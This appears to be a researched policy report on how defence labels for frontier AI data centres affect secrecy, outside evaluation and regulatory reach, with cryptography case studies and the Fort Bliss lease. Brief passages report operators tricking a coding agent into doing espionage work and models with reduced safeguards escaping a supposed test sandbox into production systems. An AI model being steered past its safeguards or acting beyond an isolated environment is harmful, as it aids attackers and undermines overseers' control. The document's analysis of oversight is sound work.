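# How labelling AI computing as defence infrastructure affects safety oversight and outside evaluation

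## What it means to label AI computing as defence infrastructure

Frontier computing means the data centres and chips that companies use to train and run the most capable AI models. Private firms own nearly all of it, but governments have begun to treat it as a national security asset. They offer military land for it, buy capacity in it, run command and intelligence software on it, and keep secret some of what they learn about the models. Any such official act is a defence designation. Critical infrastructure status, which a government gives to assets the country cannot do without, is strictly a civilian label, but it also carries some secrecy, and people often group it with the military labels.

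An official who uses the phrase "defence infrastructure" may therefore be labelling a building, a budget, a use or a piece of information. Someone who hears only that a data centre "is now a defence asset" cannot tell whether a journalist can still obtain the lease or a safety researcher can still test the model.

### Why regulators and evaluators care about the computing

The Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) defined a frontier AI data centre as one that can produce, within a reasonable time, a model that roughly matches or beats the state of the art. The order also defined a model weight as a numerical parameter that helps determine the model's outputs. In practice, a trained model is a very large file of these numbers, so both thieves and governments care where it is stored.

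Computing is also something that regulators can count. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model (the Act's term for a model able to perform many different tasks) poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. To see how that compares with a real building, take an imaginary data centre that draws 500 megawatts. Its owner trains a commercial model there and sells a fifth of the capacity, 100 megawatts, to a defence ministry. Suppose that each chip is of the class of Nvidia's H100, needs 1.4 kilowatts with its cooling and networking, and performs 10^15 operations a second, of which training makes useful work of 40%. Then:

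- 500 megawatts ÷ 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 357,000 chips
- 357,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10^20 operations a second
- 10^25 ÷ (1.4 × 10^20) ≈ 70,000 seconds, or about 19 hours

The owner's four-fifths of the site would take about a day. Newer chips would be quicker.

Evaluators worry instead that outsiders see too little. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe that most third-party assessments rely on public information and public products. They expect these sources to become less adequate, partly because developers may run their most dangerous systems only in-house and partly because developers will publish less about hazards that criminals could exploit. Using deeper access, the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre (renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026), have already found safety problems in models before release, and the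 developers fixed them.

### Three kinds of scrutiny

Public transparency is what anyone can learn without special permission, from company reports, planning files and court records, or by asking a government for its papers. In the United States, people mainly ask under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request a federal agency's records. The Act does not cover a private company's own files, so the owner of the imaginary data centre never had to answer such a request. The public could obtain only what the owner had given to an agency or what the agency had written itself. Agencies may also refuse requests for several reasons, including that the record is classified or contains a firm's confidential commercial information.

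Outside evaluation means testing or auditing by people who work for neither the developer nor the agency using the model. In the United States it has mostly depended on the developer's consent. Brundage and colleagues report that developers grant non-public access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that they have a large say over timing, scope and publication. A defence designation therefore reduces outside evaluation that is already fairly limited.

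Regulatory reach is the set of activities that a regulator can lawfully demand information about, inspect or penalise. At the imaginary site, a state air-quality agency has reach over the backup generators and a consumer protection authority has reach over how the owner sells its chatbot, and both can act without the owner's agreement.

### Critical infrastructure status

Congress wrote the legal definition of critical infrastructure in 2001, shortly after the September 11 attacks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), it covers physical or virtual systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health. The definition doesn't list sectors, but presidents have done so by directive. There are now 16, each with a responsible federal agency. The Cybersecurity and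 Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, coordinates the sectors, mostly through voluntary partnerships with infrastructure owners.

No US president has made AI one of the country's 16 critical infrastructure sectors, though New America, a think tank, reads President Biden's 2024 memorandum on critical infrastructure as covering data centres in general. In August 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked for an AI sector. Its paper, *The Invisible Backbone*, applied CISA's proposed four-part test: the assets must form a coherent sector, their disruption must be debilitating, existing rules must fall short, and coordination must bring real benefits. Space systems and the bioeconomy had also been proposed as sectors, but officials added neither in 2024. They thought space systems were already too spread out across other sectors,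 and that the risks to the bioeconomy were not distinctive enough.

In CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, says that a programme called ANCHOR-CI, new in July 2026, lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. The owner of the imaginary data centre could therefore acquire the status by this shorter route, without any presidential decision about AI. The status would bring free help with cyber incidents and tailored intelligence about threats, but it would not settle which agency is in charge. At a House hearing in spring 2026, Representative Andy Ogles complained that the current framework does not make clear which agency is responsible for understanding the risk to data centres (ClearanceJobs, *Congress Questions Whether AI Data Centers Should Be Declared Critical Infrastructure*,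 2026).

The secrecy comes from a separate 2002 statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure Information Disclosure and Homeland Security* recounts that a presidential commission in the 1990s found companies reluctant to share confidential business information with the government. Congress responded with a promise of confidentiality, now in title 6 of the U.S. Code (2024). If the owner sends the Department of Homeland Security a memo describing how an intruder nearly copied the model's weights, and marks it with the prescribed sentence claiming protection, the government must refuse a journalist's freedom of information request for it. A state that receives a copy may not release it under its own records law. If the owner sent the memo in good faith, no authority or private party may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the owner's written consent. An official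 who leaks it faces up to a year in prison.

However, the protection covers only the memo, not the event it describes. Congress and the Government Accountability Office may read the memo, and prosecutors may use it. A regulator with the power to demand the server logs may still demand them from the owner, and a firm that sends the memo must still meet any duty to report the same facts elsewhere. The protection also does not cover information that a firm submits for a permit or in a regulatory proceeding. Journalists lose less than it might seem, because agencies could already withhold much confidential business information. The bar on civil suits probably matters more. Because the protection depends on the 2001 definition rather than the list of sectors, a large data centre may already be able to claim it.

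Critical infrastructure status can also add scrutiny. A 2022 law directs CISA to require critical infrastructure firms to report serious cyber incidents, although in early 2026 the Department of Homeland Security was still taking comments on the rule. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the reporting requirement to cover AI companies and a CISA task force to audit the security of their data centres. Such an audit would check whether someone could break in, but would not assess whether the model is safe.

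Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, reported in November that industry groups were still pressing for the designation, and cited sources who expected it to be used mainly to increase surveillance of AI's critics.

### A site on military land

The defence secretary and the military departments can lease base land to private tenants under section 2667 of title 10 of the US Code, the statute behind the Army's base leases. In July 2025, President Trump applied that power to AI data centres in the *Executive Order Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. The order defines a data centre project as one needing more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI work. It also allows competitive leasing of sites on military installations, according to PolicyRisk's *President Orders Fast-Pass for AI Data Centers on Uncle Sam's Land*.

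If the imaginary data centre stood on such land, its owner would be a tenant. The owner would still own the model, and the weights would remain a trade secret. A military lease does not by itself make a model classified, so an evaluator in another city could still send it test questions over the internet.

When a data centre is on a military base, the base commander decides who enters, so an auditor who wants to inspect the server halls or a county official who wants to check the generators needs a pass and perhaps an escort. On some bases the federal government also has sole legal jurisdiction, and much state law may not apply there. However, the lease is a federal record, so the public can request it, unlike a contract between two private firms.

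When the government leases land for data centres, it can also set conditions for tenants. Biden's January 2025 order told the defence and energy secretaries to require each tenant running a frontier data centre to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). The agreement would cover research and evaluations to assess "national-security or other significant risks" from the models the tenant developed or ran at the site. Tenants would also have had to report their sources of investment and follow security standards for protecting weights. Under those terms, the imaginary owner would have faced more outside evaluation by moving onto military land than by staying off it. President Trump revoked the order in July 2025, and its replacement covered permits, money and land but not testing.

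### A defence contract

The sale of 100 megawatts to the ministry is a designation by budget. In the United States, a contracting officer makes this kind of designation by signing an agreement. The Federal Acquisition Regulation and its defence supplement usually govern the agreement, but some more flexible agreements are exempt from most of those rules. Research grants and loans from defence agencies are also designations by budget.

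Defence funding alone does not exempt AI computing from civilian regulation. The state's air-quality agency can still regulate the generators, and the consumer authority can still regulate the chatbot. The EU AI Act's exclusion depends on military purpose, so a contract alone does not trigger it either. The ministry's copy of the contract is a federal record that the public can request, except for any parts the ministry withholds as confidential business information.

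The contract's terms can restrict the owner more than the law does. American defence contracts have long included a standard clause that forbids the contractor to release even unclassified information about the contract without the contracting officer's approval. An evaluator could keep testing the commercial model, but the owner might be unable to tell them that the ministry runs a modified version with some refusals switched off. Contracts can also require more testing. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audit requirements into their purchases, with the strictest ones for uses such as defence and health.

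### National security system status

Depending on how the ministry uses its fifth of the site, the computing there may also count as a national security system under US law. The definition, in section 3552 of title 44 (reprinted by CustomsMobile), covers information systems run by a government agency or by a contractor on its behalf. The system must be used for intelligence activities, codes and code-breaking, command and control of forces, or equipment that forms part of a weapon, or be critical to military or intelligence missions. Routine business software, such as payroll, does not qualify under the last of these categories. The agency responsible for the system applies the definition, and no outside body has to approve the result.

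The label applies to a system, so it may cover only part of a building. It covers the ministry's 100 megawatts if the ministry uses them to sort satellite images for targeting, even though the owner's technicians replace the failed drives, but not if the ministry uses them to process payroll. The label does not cover the commercial model that the owner trains in the next hall, but it does cover a copy of that model running inside the targeting system.

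The Department of Homeland Security can order civilian agencies to fix a security flaw, but defence and intelligence officials have authority over national security systems, and the National Security Agency leads on the technical side. These systems are also exempt from White House rules on how civilian agencies must test and document their AI. Outside evaluators have no access unless the agency operating the system invites them.

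A parallel definition in the U.S. Code's *Applicability to national security systems* (2023), which governs how agencies manage and buy information technology, refers to systems "operated by the Federal Government" and, unlike the definition in the information security rules, does not mention contractors. On a literal reading, the same contractor-run servers could be a national security system under the information security rules but not under the technology management rules.

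### Classification, clearance and need to know

Only people with a security clearance and a need to know may lawfully see classified information. The American rules come mainly from an executive order that President Obama signed in 2009. The order sets three levels of classification according to how much harm disclosure could do to national security: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. Particularly sensitive intelligence also goes into separate compartments. The president, agency heads and their delegates decide what to classify. The order forbids them to classify information to hide a violation of law or spare an agency embarrassment.

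A clearance is an official finding that the government can trust a person with information up to a given level. It follows a background check on matters such as debts, foreign contacts and criminal history, and an agency or a contractor has to sponsor the person. Someone with a clearance must also have a "need to know", which means that the holder of the information has decided the person requires a particular document for an official task. An auditor with a Top Secret clearance would therefore have no automatic right to read anything at the imaginary data centre.

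Classification applies to information, not hardware. A server has no secrecy level when it leaves the factory. Once a ministry loads Secret files onto it, staff must handle the machine as Secret, in an approved room, until they have wiped or destroyed its storage. Servers in the next rack that hold only a commercial model carry no such restriction.

The 2009 order also limits what officials may classify to information that the government owns, controls, or has produced or commissioned. That is the legal reason why neither a lease nor a contract for spare capacity turns the owner's model into a state secret. The ministry could classify its own prompts, the data it uses to adapt the model and the resulting version. It could also classify what it finds out about the commercial model, as the US government does with the threshold of cyber capability against which the National Security Agency's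 director judges frontier models. A product can be on public sale while the government's assessment of its dangers is secret. (Nuclear weapons information follows a stricter statute of its own.)

Agencies may refuse any public request for classified information. This leaves only cleared oversight, which is scrutiny by people allowed to see the material, such as inspectors general and congressional committees. A regulator may keep its legal power but be unable to use it if none of its inspectors holds a clearance.

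Applied one at a time to the imaginary site, the designations have these effects under American law:

| Designation | What it covers at the site | Public transparency | Outside evaluation | Regulatory reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure status | Security information that the owner volunteers to the government | Narrows: no release of the marked papers | Leaves alone | Mostly leaves alone; may add incident reporting, but limits use of the marked papers in civil suits |
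| Site on military land | The ground and the gate | Mostly leaves alone; the lease becomes a federal record | Leaves remote testing alone; narrows site visits | Narrows entry, and on some bases state authority |
| Defence contract | The ministry's 100 megawatts and the terms of sale | Narrows what the owner may disclose | Leaves the commercial model alone; narrows access to the ministry's version | Leaves alone |
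| National security system status | Qualifying systems on the ministry's share | Narrows | Removes for those systems, unless the agency invites it | Removes civilian federal security and AI-use rules for those systems |
| Classification | Particular documents, data and test results | Removes | Removes for evaluators without clearance and need to know | Narrows to officials who hold both |

The table separates the ministry's fifth from the owner's four-fifths, which works for a test of a single model but less well for an audit of a company. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole organisation, including how it allocates its computing, because a sound verdict on one model can miss a risk elsewhere in the firm. To confirm that the owner had trained no undeclared model, an auditor would need an account of every chip on the site. At the rates worked out earlier, the ministry's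 100 megawatts alone would pass the EU's threshold in about four days. If the owner cannot discuss that share, the auditor has to take its use on trust. An ordinary nondisclosure clause could create this gap even if nothing on the site were classified.

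## The security case for the label and the safety case against it

People who want governments to treat frontier computing as a defence asset fear that a hostile state will copy or destroy the best models. They would accept an auditor being unable to check part of a data centre. Their opponents fear that a model will have a dangerous fault and that nobody able to fix it will hear of it. They think serious faults go unnoticed when auditors have to accept part of a data centre unchecked.

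### The case for protection

The argument runs as follows:

1. Frontier models have military value.
2. A foreign state could steal their weights.
3. Companies cannot stop a determined state on their own.
4. Some test results would help attackers.
5. The state should therefore protect frontier computing and keep some of what it learns there secret.

*Securing the Stack* (2026) defends much of this argument. It was published by the American Security Project, a Washington think tank that wants AI data centres to become the 17th critical infrastructure sector. Its main proposals concern security standards, staffing and electricity, not secrecy about test results. The US government acts on the case for secrecy by classifying its threshold for dangerous cyber capability.

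The evidence for military value is clearest in cyber operations. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recount in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the operators tricked Anthropic's coding agent into doing an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work against about thirty organisations. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and campaigns so far have relied on familiar weaknesses such as default passwords. This could mean that frontier models merely speed up ordinary hacking, but the models are improving quickly. By July 2026 the strongest closed models could complete a simulated 32-step intrusion into a corporate network in six or seven out of ten attempts. The same task would take a human expert about 20 hours.

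A harder objection is that spies can download open models instead of stealing closed ones. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may copy. The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested it against closed American models. On the simulated network, the best American models completed an average of 28.5 steps, while Kimi K3 managed only 17. On 41 recent flaws in a browser engine, it never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most severe outcome, while the best closed models did so on about twenty. A thief would therefore still gain a good deal from a closed model's weights. That advantage would shrink as open models caught up, so protecting the weights would help only temporarily.

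Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists foreign intelligence services, non-state groups and insiders as possible thieves of model weights, but gives no example of a stolen frontier model. This is weak evidence that none has been stolen, because American Security Project found that data centres rarely report physical intrusions and have no general duty to do so. A theft could also go unnoticed, since copying leaves the original in place. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte each the file would be 2.8 terabytes and fit on a portable drive. An employee could be a bigger danger than a hacker. American Security Project cites industry surveys in which insider breaches were five times as frequent as external ones, and notes that no general federal rule requires background checks for people who work in AI data centres.

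The evidence that companies cannot stop a state comes mostly from other industries. In February 2024 CISA reported that Chinese state hackers, in a campaign known as Volt Typhoon, had kept access to some American communications, energy, transport and water networks for at least five years. The FBI identified about 200 victims, including a small-town electricity and water utility in Massachusetts where the hackers were in the systems for ten months. A frontier developer can afford far better security than a small utility. But all four sectors were already classed as critical infrastructure, and that status did not keep the hackers out. The American Security Project proposes binding security standards, a stronger remedy than the label.

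Physical attack is a better example of a threat that companies cannot handle alone. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. No cloud company runs its own air defences. However, according to Brookings, Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards chose the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Selling capacity to a defence ministry may therefore make a data centre a likelier target.

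When an evaluator's test reveals a way past a model's refusals, criminals who learn the method can use it until the developer fixes the flaw. But in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) distinguish such specific vulnerabilities from general details about risk, which they think developers can publish safely. The Kimi K3 assessment contained scores and no instructions for an attack. A criminal might still use a bare score to choose which model to download, but anyone can learn much the same by trying the model, and publishing the score also warns defenders. The premise justifies withholding particular details, often only until someone has fixed the problem.

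Protective restrictions can also hurt the defenders they are meant to help. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain licences before any foreign person could use its two most advanced models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

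### The case against closure

The opposing argument is shorter:

1. Outsiders find faults that insiders miss or have reason to hide.
2. Secrecy shrinks the pool of reviewers.
3. An agency that depends on a system judges it leniently.
4. Closing frontier computing to outsiders therefore raises the risk that a serious failure goes undetected.

In a report requested by California's governor, Bommasani and colleagues make the general case for outside evaluation. Thousands of people are willing to test models, far more than any developer employs, and they have more varied backgrounds and no commercial tie to the developer. The report cites ExxonMobil as an example of insiders with a reason to hide something. The company's researchers modelled future global warming with 63 to 83% accuracy while its public statements treated such projections as speculative.

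Insiders also make honest mistakes. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had reached Hugging Face's production systems while running with reduced safeguards in what OpenAI believed was an isolated test environment. Woodward and Rogoyski blame inadequate isolation and the decision to disable safeguards, rather than any intention by the models. An outside reviewer might have questioned the isolation beforehand, though not necessarily.

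Outside reviewers also miss flaws. HAWK is a digital signature scheme that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has had under open review. According to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took 60 hours and about $100,000 to find a weakness that years of expert review had missed. The attack halved the scheme's effective key strength. Anthropic could examine HAWK because its designers had published it. A defender of closure could argue that an agency can now run such a model internally and do without outside reviewers, but a closed agency would have to think of running the test itself and then be willing to act on an unwelcome result.

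A small pool of reviewers can share a blind spot, and its members may all work for organisations that want the same answer. These risks remain even when a few cleared specialists know more than everyone outside, as has sometimes happened in cryptography.

The claim about lenient judges depends on incentives. If analysts use a model every day, a failed safety test takes it away from them, so their agency has a reason to read a doubtful result generously. A defence ministry also has a strong reason to be strict, because soldiers suffer when their equipment fails. But that reason applies more to faults the user notices, such as a targeting system that misses, than to harm that falls on other people or appears years later, as it did around the American nuclear weapons plants.

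### What the National Security Agency's secrecy cost

The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and helps secure American ones. Since the 1970s it has repeatedly asked outside experts to accept designs it would not explain. Its director now decides which AI models exceed the classified threshold of cyber capability, so the agency's record with cryptographers bears on whether outsiders will believe those decisions.

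IBM developed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher for commercial and government data, around 1974, with technical advice from the NSA. It became a national standard in 1977. The government published the whole algorithm, but nobody explained the choice of its eight "S-boxes" (lookup tables that each turn six bits into four), and many people suspected a trap door.

Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, finally gave the reason. Coppersmith had worked on the design at IBM, where the team already knew of an attack now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker has the target machine encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a known way. DES combines message bits with key bits by "exclusive or" (⊕), an operation in which two identical bits cancel. For two inputs a and b and a key k:

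(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The key cancels out, so the attacker can follow the difference between the messages without knowing the key. If an S-box turns one input difference into the same output difference unusually often, the attacker can predict the pattern through later rounds and work back to the key. IBM therefore chose S-boxes in which no more than 8 of the 32 possible pairs with a given input difference produce the same output difference. Each S-box along the attacker's path then multiplies the chance of a correct prediction by a quarter or less, so n S-boxes reduce it to roughly (1/4)^n. Even the improved attack that the cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir later published needed about 10^14 chosen messages, too many to be practical.

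After discussions with the NSA, the designers kept quiet because an explanation would have revealed an attack that worked on many other ciphers. Biham and Shamir, in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, put the silence at 18 years. This strongly supports the security case, since the secret was real and would have been useful to enemies. But the silence also harmed others. In the 1980s, Japan's NTT proposed a cipher called FEAL, presumably without knowing of the attack, and outside researchers later broke versions of it with the same ideas.

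Coppersmith credits the S-boxes to IBM, while a declassified NSA history credits the agency with helping to strengthen them. The same history records that the NSA pressed for a 48-bit key instead of a 64-bit one before settling on 56 bits. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman objected in the 1970s that 56 bits were too few, and in January 1999 volunteers and a purpose-built machine found a DES key in 22 hours and 15 minutes. Outsiders had judged the public key length correctly, though they had been wrong about the secret tables.

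The NSA's conduct over Dual_EC, a generator of the random numbers that encryption keys depend on, was much worse. The standard fixes two points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. When the generator's secret state is a number s, it outputs most of the first coordinate of the point sQ and computes its next state from sP. Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d such that P = dQ. That person can guess the few missing bits of the output, recover the point sQ, and calculate:

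d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

This gives the generator's next state and therefore all its later output. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) explains that the designer could easily have chosen the parameters this way. Nobody else could check, because working out d from P and Q is infeasible.

Cryptographers warned about the generator before NIST adopted it. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, a history compiled by researchers, dates the first warnings to when the standard was still a draft. Two independent public studies appeared in early 2006 and, according to a letter to NIST on the cr.yp.to blog (2014), showed the generator's failings "clearly and indisputably". NIST still adopted it that June. Patent records that Project Bullrun examined show that the NSA knew of the possible back door by 2005. NIST did not advise against using the generator until September 2013, after press reports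 based on leaked documents had linked it to an NSA programme. It removed the generator from the standard in June 2015.

Dual_EC supports the safety case, but it also shows that outside evaluation needs a regulator with enough expertise and independence to act on what evaluators find. Outsiders found the fault, but their finding made no difference for seven years. According to Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* (2014), NIST's expert reviewers blamed the agency's lack of expertise and its excessive trust in the NSA, whose work it should have been checking. Secrecy had also limited outside review earlier. Kelsey, who was at NIST, recalls in *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG* that the banking standards body where the work began did not make its documents public, which made academic feedback hard to get.

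Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of the RSA cipher and a member of the committee that advised NIST, thought few people had used Dual_EC. But in remarks reported by Threatpost, he wrote that the damage to NIST's credibility was "considerable" and that other standards developed with the NSA now needed review.

The elliptic curves that NIST published in 2000 were an obvious candidate for suspicion. Each came with a "seed", an arbitrary number that a scrambling function turns into part of the curve's definition. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the NSA had supplied the seeds without explanation. The scrambling prevents anyone from choosing a curve directly, but someone who can try enough seeds might find one that gives a secretly weak curve. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, considers the suspicion reasonable, given what the NSA had done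 with Dual_EC.

In October 2026 Anthropic reported that the seeds came from an ordinary random number routine started from the computer's clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed this by rebuilding the procedure. This finding sharply limits how far anyone could have rigged the choice. There were about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and allowing 16 candidate curves for each starting time gives about a billion options (2^30). One feared rigging method needed 2^70, about a trillion times as many. Valsorda still cannot explain why the NSA passed over roughly half of the seeds that met its known criteria, but the allowance of 16 candidates more than covers that.

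The harm from the silence is easy to exaggerate. The curves protect much of the web, and Valsorda writes that practitioners had no serious concerns about them even before the discovery. DES also spread quickly despite the rumours. The doubts mostly affected non-specialists, and competitors sometimes benefited from them. Koblitz and Menezes, in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (2015), recall that supporters of RSA accused the NSA of putting a back door in a rival signature scheme in the early 1990s. Still, outsiders could not tell from the unexplained numbers whether the NSA was protecting a real strength, was exploiting a back door or had simply not recorded where its seeds came from. An official assurance that an AI model had passed a classified safety test would be just as hard to judge.

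### Guarding weights without hiding findings

Cryptographers now usually publish a cipher in full and keep only the key secret. A developer cannot copy this exactly, because it must protect a closed model's weights while giving outsiders some access to test the model. But it can guard the weights and still publish what testers learn. Bommasani and colleagues list insider-threat detection, access controls and confidential computing (hardware that shields data while a chip is using it) among the measures that protect weights. None of these measures requires a government to hide test results, such as how often a model deceives its users.

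The Kimi K3 assessment, for example, included scores for closed American models tested with their safeguards disabled, and the scores gave no one a way to copy those models. CAISI has since halted its public reports. Developers already advertise their models' abilities, so a high score adds little to what thieves know about which model to steal. Anthropic, as Woodward and Rogoyski note, had publicised that an early version of its strongest model, working unaided, found serious security holes in all the major browsers and operating systems.

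Security and openness conflict over access to models. An evaluator can send questions to a model over the internet without access to its weights, but some tests require access to its internal workings, and each additional person with that access is a possible insider threat. Testing on the owner's premises and machines reduces this risk but does not remove it.

Some findings also need to stay secret. A report on how an intruder nearly reached the weights would help the next intruder, and a working attack on other people's software should go first to those who can repair it. In most such cases, the secrecy can end once someone has fixed the flaw. But a finding that would reveal a general method of attack, as an explanation of the S-boxes would have done, may have to stay secret for years because there is no quick repair.

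A government can then publish the verdict and let cleared overseers check the reasons. The US Senate Intelligence Committee did this for DES in 1978, when it published an unclassified summary that cleared the NSA of tampering with the design but found that the agency had persuaded IBM to accept the shorter key. People still suspected the S-boxes until outside researchers published differential cryptanalysis in 1990 and could see for themselves that the S-boxes resisted it.

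## How military siting and critical infrastructure status change public review

When a company builds a data centre on private land in the United States, most of the public review happens locally. A city or county decides whether its zoning allows the building, a state agency issues permits for the generators, and a utility works out whether the grid can supply the power. Residents can object at hearings and vote out officials who approve the project. On a military base, the Army or the Air Force makes the main decision as landlord, and residents have fewer ways to stop a project.

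*Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) cites a University of Pennsylvania poll from August 2026 in which about three in five American adults opposed new data centres in their area. *Enlisting the Army in the AI Boom* (In These Times) reports that in the November midterms, voters passed 46 of 47 ballot measures restricting data centres. Local ballot measures generally cannot restrict data centres on federal land.

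### How a base lease works

The U.S. Army uses section 2667 to rent out land it wants to keep but does not currently need, through what it calls enhanced use leases. In an early 2026 solicitation covering four bases, it offered 50-year terms at no less than fair market value, payable in cash or in kind. The tenant would finance, build, own and run the data centre, and restore the land when the lease ends. The Army said its objective was to "maximize the financial return" from the land, although the Army secretary later described the AI in these buildings as a strategic asset.

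*Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump's July 2025 order, directs the defence secretary to lease land for "Qualifying Projects". A project can qualify by size, with $500 million of committed capital spending or more than 100 megawatts of new load. It can also qualify because it "protects national security", a phrase the order does not define, or because one of four cabinet secretaries designates it. A fairly small data centre could therefore get the same fast treatment solely because it is labelled as protecting national security.

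Tenants on military bases are still subject to some state law. The Army's solicitation requires them to obey all applicable federal, state and local laws, but it does not specify which ones apply. According to AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters*, the Constitution generally shields federal facilities from state permits unless Congress clearly waives that protection, as it did in the Clean Air Act. The institute, an advocacy group, wants Congress to waive it for data centres that draw on local aquifers or regional power lines.

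A private tenant's building is not quite a federal facility, though. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed a state to require a permit from a company mining in a national forest. The Court distinguished limits on environmental damage from decisions about how to use federal land. By that reasoning, a state could probably enforce pollution limits against a data centre on a base, but a county probably could not use zoning to keep the data centre out.

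Federal leases give the agency leasing out the land broader inspection rights than most private ground leases do, according to *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (Doran, Morton and colleagues, 2026). A developer that also signs federal contracts may face audits, and can be liable for fraud if it gives the government false information. But the inspectors work for the agency that wants the data centre built, and the public sees their findings only if someone requests them and the agency releases them.

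Physical access depends on whether the data centre is inside the base's security perimeter. The U.S. Air Force promises in its *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions* to try to move the perimeter so that people can reach a data centre without passing through base security. If it succeeds, a reporter could stand at the gate as at any private site. Otherwise, everyone who works there must meet the base's security requirements.

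### Environmental review and its exclusions

Putting a data centre on a military base adds one kind of public review. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them, and leasing federal land normally counts as a major action. A private data centre on private land often involves no federal decision and so gets no review under the Act. However, the Act requires only that agencies study the effects, and an agency may still approve a harmful project.

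The study can be a full environmental impact statement or a shorter assessment. An agency can skip both if the project falls within a "categorical exclusion", a class of actions that normally have no significant effect. The July 2025 order gave agencies 10 days to identify existing exclusions that could speed up data centre projects, and directed the White House's Council on Environmental Quality to help create more. An agency would struggle to argue that a gigawatt-scale gas plant normally has no significant effect, so exclusions are more likely to matter for smaller parts of a project, such as a substation or a road.

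The order also narrows what counts as a federal action. If federal loans or grants cover less than half of a project's cost, agencies are to presume that they lack enough control over it to trigger a review. This helps developers who build on private land with federal subsidies, but it should not help those who lease land on a military base, because the lease is itself a federal decision.

Under another provision, the federal permitting council may publish qualifying projects and their review schedules on an online dashboard, so residents would at least know when each decision was due. Their chance to comment is less certain because the Council on Environmental Quality withdrew the government-wide regulations on environmental reviews in 2025, and each agency now relies on its own procedures. The military can also keep classified parts of a review from the public, as the Supreme Court confirmed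 in *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981).

### Fort Bliss

The best-documented case is at Fort Bliss, on the edge of El Paso, Texas. In March 2026 the Army conditionally selected the investment firm Carlyle to negotiate a lease of about 1,384 acres there (U.S. Army, *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers*, 2026). The Army had already reduced the parcel for cultural and environmental reasons (DefenseScoop, *Army looks to lease out land on 4 military installations*). It required bidders to describe their plans for local outreach, partly to assess "any risks or opposition to execution of the Project".

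Army officials told reporters in April that the site would start with about 100 megawatts of computing in 2027 and need 3 gigawatts by 2029. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the local utility, El Paso Electric, has about 2.9 gigawatts of generating capacity in total. The Army thought combined-cycle gas turbines were the most likely source of power, but had not decided who would build them. It promised that the data centre would be "water neutral" but did not explain how. At a community meeting, Carlyle's representative did not answer questions about the project.

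Even the project's size was unclear. Representative Veronica Escobar, whose district includes El Paso, referred in May to discussions of nearly 2.5 gigawatts. Bisnow's *Army Taps KKR And Carlyle For $4B Of Data Centers* gave an expected cost of $2 billion. Construction typically costs around $10 million a megawatt, excluding chips, so $2 billion would pay for roughly 200 megawatts. The $2 billion figure may cover only an early phase.

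Escobar (2026) objected in *Rep. Escobar Letter to SECARMY on Fort Bliss Data Center* that the Army planned to begin the environmental review almost as soon as it signed a term sheet and finish it by the end of the year, even though it called the energy and water plans too preliminary to discuss. The objection is serious because reviewers cannot estimate emissions without knowing what will be burned and how much. Escobar also asked the Army to move the data centre further from homes, which would spare the neighbours some noise and pollution but put the building deeper inside land they cannot enter.

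Escobar requested a classified security briefing because the Army had not completed its anti-terrorism assessments. It would let a member of Congress question the Army about the threats but give El Paso's residents nothing they could use at a hearing.

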